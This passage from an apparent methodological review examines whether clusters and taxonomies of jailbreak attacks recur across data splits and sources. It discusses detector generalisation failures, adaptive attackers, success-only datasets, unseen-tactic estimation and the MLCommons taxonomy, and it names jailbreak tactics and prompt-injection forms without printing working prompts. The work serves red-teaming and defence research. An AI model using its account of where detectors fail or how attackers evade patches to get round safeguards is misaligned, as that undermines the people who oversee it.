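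The 0.3 correlation is only an assumption, and the true value will differ from one quantity to another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same formula to test prompts built from shared templates. Even a correlation of 0.1 in groups of 25 gives a design effect of 3.4. Kaur also reviewed nine public safety disclosures for leading models and found that none reported the dependence between test items. Red teams can avoid assuming a single correlation by using clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence directly from how the scores within each group vary together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method for test questions that come in groups.

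Adaptive attacks are an extreme case. Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial if a single expert wrote them, adjusting each in light of the last. An independent replication would start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over. The hundred prompts are especially a problem for clustering, because small revisions of one idea form the kind of dense region that algorithms such as HDBSCAN detect as a cluster.

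### Block splits and near-duplicates

A random half split puts practically every attacker in both halves. If a coin flip decides where each attack goes, the chance that all 25 attacks by one person end up in the same half is about one in 17 million. A cluster that reflects only one person's habits will therefore recur in the other half.

A block split avoids this by keeping all items from one attacker, template or seed task on the same side. In the example, 20 of the 40 attackers would go to the discovery set and the other 20 to the validation set, so one person's habits could form a cluster in only one set. It's worth running both a random split and a block split. If the adjusted Rand index is 0.8 with the random split and 0.4 with the block split, much of the apparent recurrence probably came from individual attackers. With only 20 people on each side, the result will depend on which attackers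 are assigned to each set, so the team should repeat the block split many times with different assignments.

In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use a version of this to evaluate a commercial detector of malicious prompts. They keep two texts together if both are pieces of one longer prompt or if they are near-duplicates. To find near-duplicates, they break each text into overlapping five-character fragments. They divide the number of fragments two texts share by the number that appear in at least one of them, and treat a ratio of about 0.8 or higher as a match. If A matches B and B matches C, all three stay together. They also run an ordinary random split, and the difference between the two results estimates how much leaks of this kind improve the random split's result.

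Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that matching by fragments misses many copies. A heavy paraphrase, a translation or an encoded version of a prompt may share hardly any fragments with the original. This is a serious gap for jailbreaks, which often use translation or encoding. Comparing embeddings would catch more of these copies, and Goehausen and Sousa plan to add this. But in a clustering study, a loose similarity threshold could also remove the dense groups that the analysis is supposed to find.

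Blocking on several things at once can be impossible. If all 40 attackers work through the same 50 seed requests, keeping each attacker's attacks together and each request's attacks together puts the whole dataset in one block. The team could instead split the attackers in half and the requests in half, then use attacks by the first half of the attackers on the first half of the requests for discovery, and attacks by the remaining attackers on the remaining requests for validation. This discards about half the data, because it leaves out attacks that pair attackers from one half with requests from the other.

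Even a perfect block split can only separate things that vary within the dataset. If all the data was collected with one set of instructions, one target model and one reward scheme, both sides of the split share them.

### Categories built into the generator

Automated red teaming makes this worse when the attack generator works from a list of categories. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* mined tactics from chat logs and used them to compose new attacks. Its system draws a few tactics at random from the mined pool, and a language model applies them to a plain harmful request. Two filters then discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful enough. Clustering these attacks by tactic would largely recover the mined pool in any split of the data.

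*Rainbow Teaming* (2024), an influential early method, fills a grid of categories with attacks. The paper lists as a limitation that researchers define the categories in advance and the search can't change them. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used the method with a grid of 10 risks by 12 attack styles. Each run produced 120 prompts, and the team repeated the runs until it had 800.

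If someone split those 800 prompts at random, each half would contain roughly 33 prompts in each of the 12 styles, and a good algorithm clustering by style would find the same 12 clusters in both. Comparing the result with a null model wouldn't expose a problem, because the 12 groups are real. But they exist because the researchers wrote a list of 12 styles, so their recurrence doesn't show which attacks people would invent without the list. A second run of the generator would have the same problem.

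Data of this kind can still be used to check the clustering pipeline, because the correct categories are known. If a pipeline can't recover 12 styles that were deliberately included, we have little reason to trust it on attacks whose categories are unknown.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

The most direct measurements of how much the source matters come from classifiers that detect malicious prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads during a task, such as an email. The benign prompts included everyday questions and office emails.

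Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. A simple linear classifier then learned to separate malicious from benign prompts using those activations. Fomin tested it in two ways:

- In ordinary cross-validation, the pooled prompts go into five random parts. The classifier trains on four parts and faces the fifth, and each part takes a turn as the test.
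- In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the classifier trains on every dataset except one and faces the missing one. Each dataset takes a turn here too.

The measure was AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with a whole dataset left out, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. All four models tested, from three families, scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, but their AUCs were 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower with a dataset left out.

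Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on each one. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Main contents | Accuracy with the same source in training | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, with benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
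| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role play, with benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Benign emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation, with benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Instruction overrides, with benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed on SafeGuard but fell by 25 points on Jayavibhav. Having an official test set did not help, because its prompts came from the same source as the training data.

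Fomin also trained a classifier to tell which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time. A malicious-prompt detector can use the source as a shortcut, since six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. This can't be the only explanation for the gap, because it still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contained a real mixture of malicious and benign prompts.

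Some of the 96.6% reflects how the prompts are formatted. For example, every Mosscap prompt appears with the same system message about a secret password, and every prompt from an email dataset has a subject line and a body. Researchers could strip out these features before clustering, but other traces of the source would be harder to remove. Fomin tried seven standard fixes, such as giving small datasets more weight, and they changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The largest drop came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset, which suggests that some of the information that identifies the source also helps identify attacks.

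Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, split prompts from nine public sources in two ways. One split mixed all the sources at random, and the other held out five whole sources. A classifier based on word frequencies caught 96% of malicious prompts under the random split but only 26% on the held-out sources. Gemma-2B, a small language model they trained for the task, fell from 97% to 67%. They had already removed exact duplicates, so exact repeats don't explain the drop.

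A third model, Mamba-130M, did less well on the five held-out sources than its high recall suggests. It caught about 98% of their malicious prompts. But the test contained only 100 benign prompts, and the published accuracy and recall imply that the model wrongly flagged about 40 of them, compared with a false-alarm rate of about 4% under the random split.

Performance can also differ greatly from one new source to another. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published detectors, each with a threshold fixed in advance, on attacks from several sources that shared no near-duplicates. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

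### From classifiers to clusters

These results all concern classifiers, and none of the studies tested whether clusters recur. The results still matter for clustering, most directly for label transfer, because the rule that assigns new attacks to old clusters is itself a classifier. It may fail on a new source just as a detector does. If it does, the transferred labels will disagree with the fresh clusters even if both datasets contain the same tactics.

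The source may also shape the clusters themselves. In Fomin's data, the average similarity between two text embeddings was 0.635 within a dataset and 0.545 across datasets. Clustering algorithms group items by similarity, so they may group pooled prompts partly by source. The 96.6% accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a classifier can learn to use a faint signal that a clustering algorithm would ignore, having no labels to show which differences matter.

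Datasets that supposedly contain the same kind of attack can also differ widely. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but when Fomin left each out of training in turn, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. Fomin found similar contrasts among jailbreak datasets and among prompt-injection datasets, and the differences were larger within categories than between them. Two teams could therefore use the same name for groups of prompts that have little in common.

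A red team can easily check for this problem by cross-tabulating its clusters against attackers, templates and sources. If 40 attackers are equally active, each supplies 2.5% of the data. A cluster that gets 90% of its examples from one of them probably reflects that person more than a tactic.

### Comparing clusters across studies

*Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (Masoero, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) presents a method from medical statistics for comparing clusters between datasets from separate studies, with breast cancer as its main example. The method uses the same comparison of transferred and fresh labels that Ullmann and colleagues recommend for a held-out half, but the two datasets may come from different populations and different measuring equipment. To see how much the score varies, the researchers resample the items in both datasets with replacement and repeat the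 whole comparison a hundred times or more. Masoero and colleagues point out that high scores within each study don't guarantee a high score between them. The score can also depend on which dataset supplies the clusters, so a team that tests its own clusters on public chat logs should also test the clusters from the logs on its own data.

For attack data, the team should resample by attacker instead of by single attack, because attacks by the same person are dependent. Otherwise the range of scores will look too narrow.

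The method can also score individual clusters. For any item, each of the two groupings divides the second dataset into items that share its cluster and items that don't. An item's local score measures how well those two divisions agree, and a cluster's score is the average over its members. Masoero and colleagues scored clusters this way in three public breast cancer datasets of 200, 198 and 344 patients. The basal subtype, which is the most aggressive, replicated best, while luminal A and luminal B replicated worst and were hard to tell apart. A jailbreak taxonomy could easily have the same mix, with a few categories that replicate well and others that are hard to distinguish.

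A second study doesn't remove the need for a null model. Masoero and colleagues checked that their method gives low scores on data without clusters, but they used only perfectly round clouds of points. If attacks in two sources formed the same long, continuous spread, the scores could be high without any clusters.

### When a new source isn't different enough

Public attack datasets often borrow from one another. Of the 850 requests in the new set from *Beyond AUROC*, 520 came from AdvBench. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) notes that the developers of recent prompt-injection detectors report results on their own test sets or on sets derived from the AgentDojo benchmark. Two datasets with different names and authors may therefore share seed requests or templates.

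When Fomin left either AdvBench or HarmBench out of the classifier's training data but kept the other, the classifier caught about 71% of the prompts in the missing dataset. When Fomin removed all the harmful-request data, this fell to about 45%. Leaving out only one dataset had understated how poorly the classifier handled unfamiliar data, because a similar dataset remained in the training data. A cluster that recurs in both AdvBench and HarmBench would therefore be less convincing than one that recurs in two unrelated collections.

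For many purposes, the ideal second source would be real attacks on deployed systems. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real queries from the LMSYS chat logs. Those logs mostly record ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection that could show this. The attacks that WILDTEAMING mined from chat logs are a partial substitute, but the project filtered them.

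### When a new source is too different

The main objection to requiring data from a new source is that a real cluster can fail to recur because the second population doesn't contain it. Masoero and colleagues show this with a simulation of two datasets, the first with clusters A, B and C and the second with A, B and D. Cluster C is real, but its score is close to 0 because it has no members in the second dataset. Cluster B is present in both but still loses points, because D lies close to it and the rule from the first dataset groups the two together.

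Attack datasets can differ in many such ways. A team testing a text-only chatbot will never find a cluster of attacks that hide instructions in images, and a team that writes only in English won't find multilingual tactics. Attackers also change their methods over time. Such differences may explain some of the drops in detector performance. The sources that Majhi and colleagues held out included AdvBench and HarmBench, so a detector trained to spot jailbreaks had to recognise harmful requests that may not have contained a jailbreak.

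A tactic can also be present but too rare to form a cluster. If 3% of the 300 attacks in a second dataset use false authority, there are only nine of them. An analysis that requires at least 15 items per cluster can't group those nine into their own cluster, however similar they are.

Researchers can partly separate these explanations by checking whether the old cluster has any members in the new data. Label transfer assigns every new item to some old cluster, so they should count only new attacks that lie about as close to the old centroid as the cluster's original members did. If there are hardly any, the tactic is probably missing from the new source, and the failed replication is weak evidence against the cluster. If there are many but the fresh clustering scatters them among other groups, the evidence against the cluster is much stronger.

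A better solution is to change only one thing at a time in the second collection. The team could ask the same attackers to attack another model, and ask new attackers to attack the original one. A cluster that recurs with new attackers but not with another model probably reflects a weakness of the original model. This costs more than downloading a public dataset, but a failure to recur would be far easier to interpret.

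### What each pattern of results supports

A random split is an easy test to pass, so a clear failure is strong evidence against a cluster. Data from a very different source provides a harder test. If the cluster recurs there, that is strong evidence for it, but a failure has several possible explanations.

If a cluster recurs in data from two sources, the best explanation is that it describes something beyond one collection process. This evidence is stronger the more the sources differ. Two teams that used the same seed requests and embedding model could produce the same artefact, and an arbitrary division of a continuum could also recur.

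A cluster that recurs in a split of the original dataset but not in data from a different source is probably a stable feature of the original dataset, so over-optimism is an unlikely explanation. The cluster might come from the instructions or from one attacker's habits, which a block split may expose. It might equally be a real tactic that only works on one model. In either case, a company can reasonably use it to sort next month's attacks from the same red team, but shouldn't publish it as a general category of jailbreak.

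If a cluster recurs in neither, the original result most likely came from chance or from trying too many analyses. But a small cluster in a small dataset may fail to recur because half the data contains too few of its members to form a group. The team can check this by clustering random halves of the discovery set. If the cluster usually disappears there too, the validation set was probably too small to test it.

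Occasionally a cluster may fail to recur in the split but recur in the new source, most likely because the new source has more examples of the tactic. Counting only the new source gives the right answer here, since rejecting the cluster after the split would have discarded a real category for lack of data.

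## The case that adapting attackers limit any replication

Even when a cluster recurs in data from two unrelated sources, those data contain only attacks that people have already made. Attackers choose their attacks partly by watching what works, and when a developer blocks a tactic, they can drop it or change it. On this view, researchers can't learn much from any replication about the attacks that will follow the next round of fixes, however different its sources were.

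### Exchangeability

Testing on held-out data relies on an assumption called exchangeability. Items are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that for every reordering $\pi$,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)}).$$

If the items in a discovery set and a validation set are exchangeable, any of them could just as easily have ended up in the other set, so clusters that describe one set should describe the other about equally well. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, even though each card dealt changes what remains.

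A random split always meets the condition, because each attack is assigned by chance. The split is therefore a sound test within one collection, but it doesn't make that collection exchangeable with next year's attacks. Someone whose first five prompts fail will probably try something else on the sixth, and if the sixth works, may send a dozen variations of it. The order of those prompts carries a lot of information, and the most recent ones are the best guide to what that person will try next.

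Publishing a taxonomy of jailbreak tactics may well also change next year's jailbreaks, since developers will train against the listed tactics and attackers can read the list too. Breast cancer research doesn't have this problem, because publishing the subtypes doesn't alter the tumours of later patients.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study when a developer has tested enough to stop. They call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one test to the next, because past tests then contain no information about future ones. Real attackers are more predictable than in this extreme case because they have habits, limited time and a stock of known tricks. The practical question is how fast their attacks change and what prompts the changes.

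### Attacks that depend on the defence

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalize this in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The framework covers people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier and, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), adversarial attacks too.

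For jailbreaks, let $\theta$ be the whole defence in place, including the model's safety training and any filters around it. A team that collects attacks under the present defence $\theta_0$ and splits them at random compares two samples from $\mathcal D(\theta_0)$. The team wants to use the clusters to build the next defence, $\theta_1$, which will face attacks from $\mathcal D(\theta_1)$. Agreement between the two halves, however high, doesn't show how far apart $\mathcal D(\theta_0)$ and $\mathcal D(\theta_1)$ are.

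Perdomo and colleagues deal with this gap by assuming that similar models lead to similar data:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2.$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A small $\varepsilon$ means that people respond weakly to changes in the model. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the loss function is well behaved, a developer who keeps retraining on the latest data will settle on a model that is best for the data it brings about. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle.

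According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), almost all earlier research in the area assumed this kind of weak, smooth response. That assumption is doubtful for jailbreaks. Blocking a single phrase is a tiny change to a defence, but if a popular template contains that phrase, everyone who uses the template has to switch at once.

Suppose attackers know two tactics, and the developer can defend against only one at a time. The developer always blocks whichever was more common in the last round, and the attackers always use the other. Encoding dominates the first round, role play the second, encoding the third, and so on forever. A random split within any round would replicate almost perfectly, yet each round would be a terrible guide to the next. (Anyone who pooled two consecutive rounds would at least learn that both tactics exist.)

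The framework of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. But attackers learn and share what they learn, so the distribution of attacks depends on the date as well as the defence. A model left unchanged for a year may face quite different attacks at the end of it.

There is good evidence that attackers can adapt when they try. As Fomin notes, Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks had bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Fomin treats this as a separate problem from the one measured by leaving out a whole dataset, because an existing dataset from another source is different but doesn't adapt to the defence under test.

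### When the dataset contains only successes

The recorded attacks can change even if the attackers don't. Many datasets keep only the attacks that worked, as WILDTEAMING did when it dropped prompts that failed against its small target model. If tactic $i$ makes up a share $a_i$ of attempts and succeeds with probability $p_i$, its share of the recorded successes is

$$s_i=\frac{a_ip_i}{\sum_j a_jp_j}.$$

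Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts before a patch and 1,000 after, with the same mix of tactics each time. The patch affects only persuasion, the tactic of arguing the model into compliance.

| Tactic | Share of attempts, both rounds | Success rate before | Share of successes before | Success rate after | Share of successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 60% | 5% | 25% | 5% | 46% |
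| Encoding | 30% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 46% |
| Persuasion | 10% | 60% | 50% | 5% | 8% |

Before the patch there are 120 successes, 60 of them from persuasion. A random split would put roughly 30 of those in each half, and both halves would show persuasion as the largest cluster. After the patch, persuasion accounts for only 5 of the 65 successes. An analysis that requires 15 items per cluster wouldn't find it, and the team might conclude that attackers had given up on persuasion even though they tried it exactly as often as before.

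Real success rates can vary far more than this. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a platform where people attack language models in 30 security challenges. Only 1.97% succeeded, and the rate for individual challenges ranged from 0.03% to 28.14%. The hardest challenge drew 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total. At a success rate of 0.03%, that is about 17 successes, or 0.4% of all 4,214. These are challenges rather than tactics, but a dataset of successes alone would contain almost nothing from the challenge that drew a quarter of the attempts.

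The obvious remedy is to keep the failed attempts. If the red team in the example had clustered all of its attempts, it would have found the same shares of 60%, 30% and 10% in both rounds. But a failed prompt is harder to interpret, and it isn't always clear that it was an attack.

A team that has only the text of the successes, but knows each tactic's success rate, can weight each success by one divided by that rate. Before the patch, this converts the tactics' shares of successes (25%, 25% and 50%) back into their shares of attempts (60%, 30% and 10%). This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that ecologists use it to correct for searching hardest where they have already found something. It can't recover a tactic that never succeeds, because that tactic has no successes to weight.

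### Copying and novelty

Attackers' incentives can raise or lower a recurrence score, and copying raises it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) took many of its jailbreaks from a website where users posted templates and voted on them. To reuse a template, users only had to paste in their own harmful request. The researchers simulated daily use by drawing templates according to their votes or how fast they were gaining votes. The resulting 3,000 prompts came from only 76 templates, an average of 39 prompts each.

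A random split would put copies of nearly every popular template in both halves. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help, because each copy has a different request attached. A block split by template would solve this by keeping all copies of a template in the same half. But copying is also part of how people attack models, and if thousands of them use the same template, it will keep turning up in new attacks for as long as it works. Developers can read the website too, though, so the most reliable cluster in this month's data may be the first one they eliminate.

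Prizes for novelty can keep tactics from recurring even when they still work. Suppose a contest pays only for tactics nobody has submitted before. If the first round turns up ten, contestants in the second round have to submit different ones, so none of the ten will recur. If the rule applies only to wording, contestants can rephrase an old tactic and be paid again, so its cluster may recur strongly. A recurrence score from either contest partly measures the payment rule. To find out whether the ten tactics recur, the organisers could recruit people who haven't seen the first round and pay them for any success.

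### Claims that can still be tested

Researchers can still test a narrower claim, such as "These five clusters describe the attacks that our contractors made on version 3 in March." Those attacks are a fixed set, so a block split by contractor can test the claim, and the result will stay true after version 4 comes out. The claim is also useful to whoever has to sort the March attacks and decide what to fix.

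Li and colleagues' basic method assumes that test tasks come from the same fixed distribution as deployment tasks. They extend it to testers who choose tasks differently, provided that the ratio between the two distributions is known and has an upper limit. For instance, testers could draw a quarter of their tasks at random from the deployment distribution and choose the rest however they like. No task then needs a weight above 4, and the weighted results still describe deployment. This works because testers control how they choose tasks and can record the probabilities. The extension doesn't cover future attacks, because no one knows the ratio between this month's attacks and those people will invent after the next patch.

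Researchers can still measure how quickly past attacks changed by splitting the data by date. They find clusters in the attacks from before a cut-off, then run the usual comparison on the later ones. A random split hides change over time because both halves contain attacks from every month. If agreement is high with a random split and much lower with a split by date, the attacks probably changed over time.

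The best measurement of this kind comes from a detector rather than from clusters. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The researchers also retrained a detector every week on its own guesses about the new prompts, with no further human labels. With one false alarm allowed per thousand harmless prompts, this cut the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, as good as retraining with correct labels. Self-training can work this well only if each week's attacks are quite similar to the previous week's, since otherwise the detector would be trained on its own mistakes.

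This supports the idea that clusters last, but there are two reasons to give it less weight. Old templates stayed in the simulated pool after their peak, which probably made the attacks look more stable than they were. More importantly, the attackers never faced this detector, and the researchers explicitly assumed that nobody was trying to evade it. The data therefore show how jailbreaks drifted as developers changed their chatbots and users swapped templates, but not how attackers would have responded to a defence built from the data.

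Splitting the data by defence version comes closer to answering that question. A team would compare attacks made before and after a particular patch, ideally by the same people under the same rules. Logs like Crucible's would allow something similar, because some challenges switched to a different model partway through and Mulla and colleagues recorded the dates.

The team can then separate the effect of the patch from the attackers' response by rerunning the old attempts against the new version. In the earlier example, if attackers carried on as before, role play, encoding and persuasion would make up 46%, 46% and 8% of successes. Suppose the second round instead gives 20%, 70% and 10%. Dividing each share by that tactic's new success rate implies that about 31% of attempts used role play, 54% encoding and 15% persuasion. So attackers moved from role play to encoding and tried persuasion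 slightly more often, even though its share of successes fell from 50% to 10%. The method assumes that each tactic's new attempts are about as skilful as its old ones. It also works poorly for long conversations, because each message depends on the model's last reply.

### Mechanisms and variants

Defenders of taxonomies can also reply that attackers mostly change the details. A template may last a few weeks while the idea behind it, such as having the model play a character with no rules, lasts for years. This fits the results of Piet and colleagues, whose month-old training data was still enough to catch about 94% of jailbreaks nine months later. They concluded that general-purpose jailbreaks evolve gradually.

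They didn't expect this to last indefinitely, though. Some automated attacks add a computer-generated string to the end of a prompt, and these look nothing like the handwritten templates in their data. To catch such attacks, they built a second system that ignores wording. It strips out the user's request, attaches ten known harmful requests to what remains, and checks whether a model answers them. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it classes the prompt as a jailbreak. The system found some new kinds of attack that the self-trained detector had missed. But on the ordinary data it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the self-trained detector at the same false-alarm rate.

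That system works on new attacks because it looks for something that every general-purpose jailbreak must do. But "makes the model answer harmful requests" covers all of these jailbreaks, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Broader categories are more likely to last as attackers adapt, but less likely to be informative. A detector's success doesn't show which categories are broad enough to last and narrow enough to be useful, because a detector only has to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. It could keep doing that even if the clusters among the jailbreaks changed completely. Researchers could look for such categories by running the same split by date with both broad and narrow clusters and comparing how long each kind lasts.

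### Estimating what remains unseen

Attackers may also bring in tactics that fit no existing cluster. A surprisingly simple formula estimates how often this should happen if nothing changes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies it to software testing and recounts that Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes. If $f_1$ is the number of categories seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of items, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next item belongs to an unseen category is

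$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If the $n$ items are shuffled, the last one comes from a new category only if no other item shares that category, so it must be one of the $f_1$ items that are alone in their categories. Every item is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last item's category is new is $f_1/n$. This argument depends entirely on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the items is equally likely.

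Huang and colleagues, whose ProbeAgent system collects agent failures, sorted 1,244 failures into 565 groups, of which 361 contained a single failure. Those 361 failures are 29% of the total, so the groups would cover about 71% of new failures. These percentages are calculated here from their counts and are not results they report.

Even with ideal sampling, the figure would be uncertain. A bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), adapted from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz, says that with probability at least $1-\gamma$ the error is no more than

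$$\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 1,244 items and 95% confidence, the bound is about 14 percentage points, which gives a range of 15% to 43%. The bound has to hold for every possible distribution, so the typical error is smaller. Böhme cites a result that the mean squared error is below $1/n$, so the typical error here is under 3 points.

The grouping rule matters at least as much as the sample size. With a stricter similarity margin, the same failures form 659 groups, three quarters of them with one member, and the estimate rises to about 40%. The classic formula also requires groups that are fixed in advance. These groups aren't fixed, because under the margin rule a new failure that closely resembles one member of a group can split that group.

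The larger problem is that ProbeAgent doesn't sample failures at random. When it explores, it picks the task category with the fewest tests so far, which should turn up more unfamiliar failures. When it finds a new kind of failure, it schedules three related tasks to see whether the failure recurs. If it does, a group that would have had one member gets several. The first rule probably raises the 29% and the second lowers it, and the counts alone can't show which effect is larger.

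Software testers face the same difficulty with fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding huge numbers of generated inputs to other software. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new parts of the code and make variations of them. Böhme called the resulting distortion adaptive sampling bias, but found that the estimates still worked fairly well for one such fuzzer on six programs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" of an undiscovered error. The chance of hitting a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns, so an engineer who trusts the estimate may stop testing far too early. Human attackers also learn, and there is no obvious reason to expect their bias to be smaller.

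Böhme also points out that an estimate covers only what the search could have found. Even if the 29% were perfectly estimated, it would therefore describe the next failure that ProbeAgent finds, not the next one a customer runs into.

Li and colleagues get much firmer guarantees by keeping the target distribution fixed. The chance of an unseen failure can then only fall as testing continues, so an upper limit from earlier tests remains valid. When they drew repeatedly from a fixed pool of about 5,000 real coding sessions, the chance fell from about 15% to below 10%. Attackers can raise this chance again, because a patch that blocks familiar tactics gives them a reason to look for new ones.

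Good-Turing is still useful as a baseline because its predictions can be checked. *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests measuring adaptive bias during a test campaign by comparing predictions with what happens. A safety team could do the same with its attack logs. If 80 of March's 1,000 attacks are each the only one in their category, about 8% of April's attacks should fit none of March's categories. If the actual figure is 20%, and the team has not changed how it collects or sorts attacks, the extra 12 percentage points are a rough measure of how much the attackers have changed.

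## The case for judging a taxonomy by its use

Tests of recurrence treat a taxonomy as a claim about which groups of attacks exist. A taxonomy can also be a tool, like the categories that nurses use to sort patients in an emergency department. Categories such as "urgent" and "less urgent" work if two nurses put the same patient in the same one and if that gets the patient the right care, even if a clustering algorithm wouldn't find those categories in the hospital's records.

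On this view, people who build a taxonomy of attacks or failures should show that others can apply it consistently and that applying it helps with some task, but they don't need to show that an algorithm would find the same categories again. Hennig's argument that the right clusters depend on the aim of the analysis supports this view, because it implies that two teams with different aims can group the same jailbreaks differently without either being wrong. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, a paper on failing AI agents, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that there is any hidden true taxonomy to recover.

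A taxonomy judged by its use can include categories that divide a continuous range. Even if "light fiction" and "heavy fiction" are only halves of such a range, a team may want both labels because the two ends need different defences. This kind of taxonomy is also easier to update when attackers invent new tactics, because the team can add a category and leave the others alone, whereas a fresh clustering might move every boundary.

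### How MLCommons built its taxonomy

The taxonomy of Maple and colleagues is a good example of deliberate design. They built it for MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks. MLCommons released it in February 2026 as version 0.7 of its jailbreak project. In the announcement, MLCommons (2026) says this version is meant to guide which attacks later benchmarks include and to let their developers justify that choice to auditors and regulators, and stresses that it is not itself a benchmark.

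The method adapts work by Nickerson and colleagues on building taxonomies in information systems research. It has eleven stages, which come down to the following steps:

1. **Fix one governing principle.** Here it is the way an attacker manipulates a single prompt. Categories can't depend on the harm requested or the attacker's intent.
2. **Collect attacks.** The team searched academic databases, code repositories and practitioners' lists for attacks from 2015 to 2025. The items are reusable types of attack rather than single prompts. A separate rule admits attacks that suddenly become prominent.
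3. **Set stopping rules** that define when the taxonomy is finished.
4. **Draft a tree from the top down.** The draft has four broad families, and each further division follows a single stated rule.
5. **Test the tree from the bottom up.** The team places every collected attack in exactly one end category, according to its dominant mechanism. It flags attacks that fit several categories or none. It first tries to fix these cases with tighter definitions, and splits or merges categories only if that fails.
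6. **Alternate between the two directions** until the stopping rules hold. If an attack still doesn't fit, the team tries out a new branch and looks for other attacks that work the same way.
7. **Write a labelling guide.** Every end category gets a definition, cues for what to include and exclude, and at least one real example.

The objective stopping rules are that no category needs adding, splitting or merging, no two categories describe the same mechanism, every category has a real example, and every attack fits exactly one category. Other rules require judgement, such as whether the tree is a manageable size and whether practitioners can understand its distinctions.

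Annotators must place each prompt in only one category so that its result doesn't count towards two success rates. Otherwise, a difference between two versions of the benchmark might come from the labelling rather than the model.

### What the stopping rules can establish

After each round of revision, the team places its whole collection of attacks in the tree again. When the rules hold, the tree fits the discovery set, meaning the attacks that shaped it. Builders who keep revising until no attack is left over will nearly always reach this point. The rules are a good check on consistency, but they can't show how well the tree fits attacks its builders haven't seen.

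The team also achieved the perfect fit partly by leaving out difficult cases. The taxonomy doesn't cover prompts that combine several techniques when none is clearly dominant. That may exclude a lot, since most of the dialogues that Giarrusso and colleagues labelled by hand involve more than one technique. (Those dialogues often run over several turns, so single prompts may overlap less.)

A fair test would use attacks that first appeared after the taxonomy's release. People who had no part in building the taxonomy would classify them using only the labelling guide. The share of attacks that fit exactly one category would measure coverage, and kappa would show whether different people read the guide the same way. Maple and colleagues set themselves this standard when they treat agreement between independent annotators as a prerequisite for meaningful analysis.

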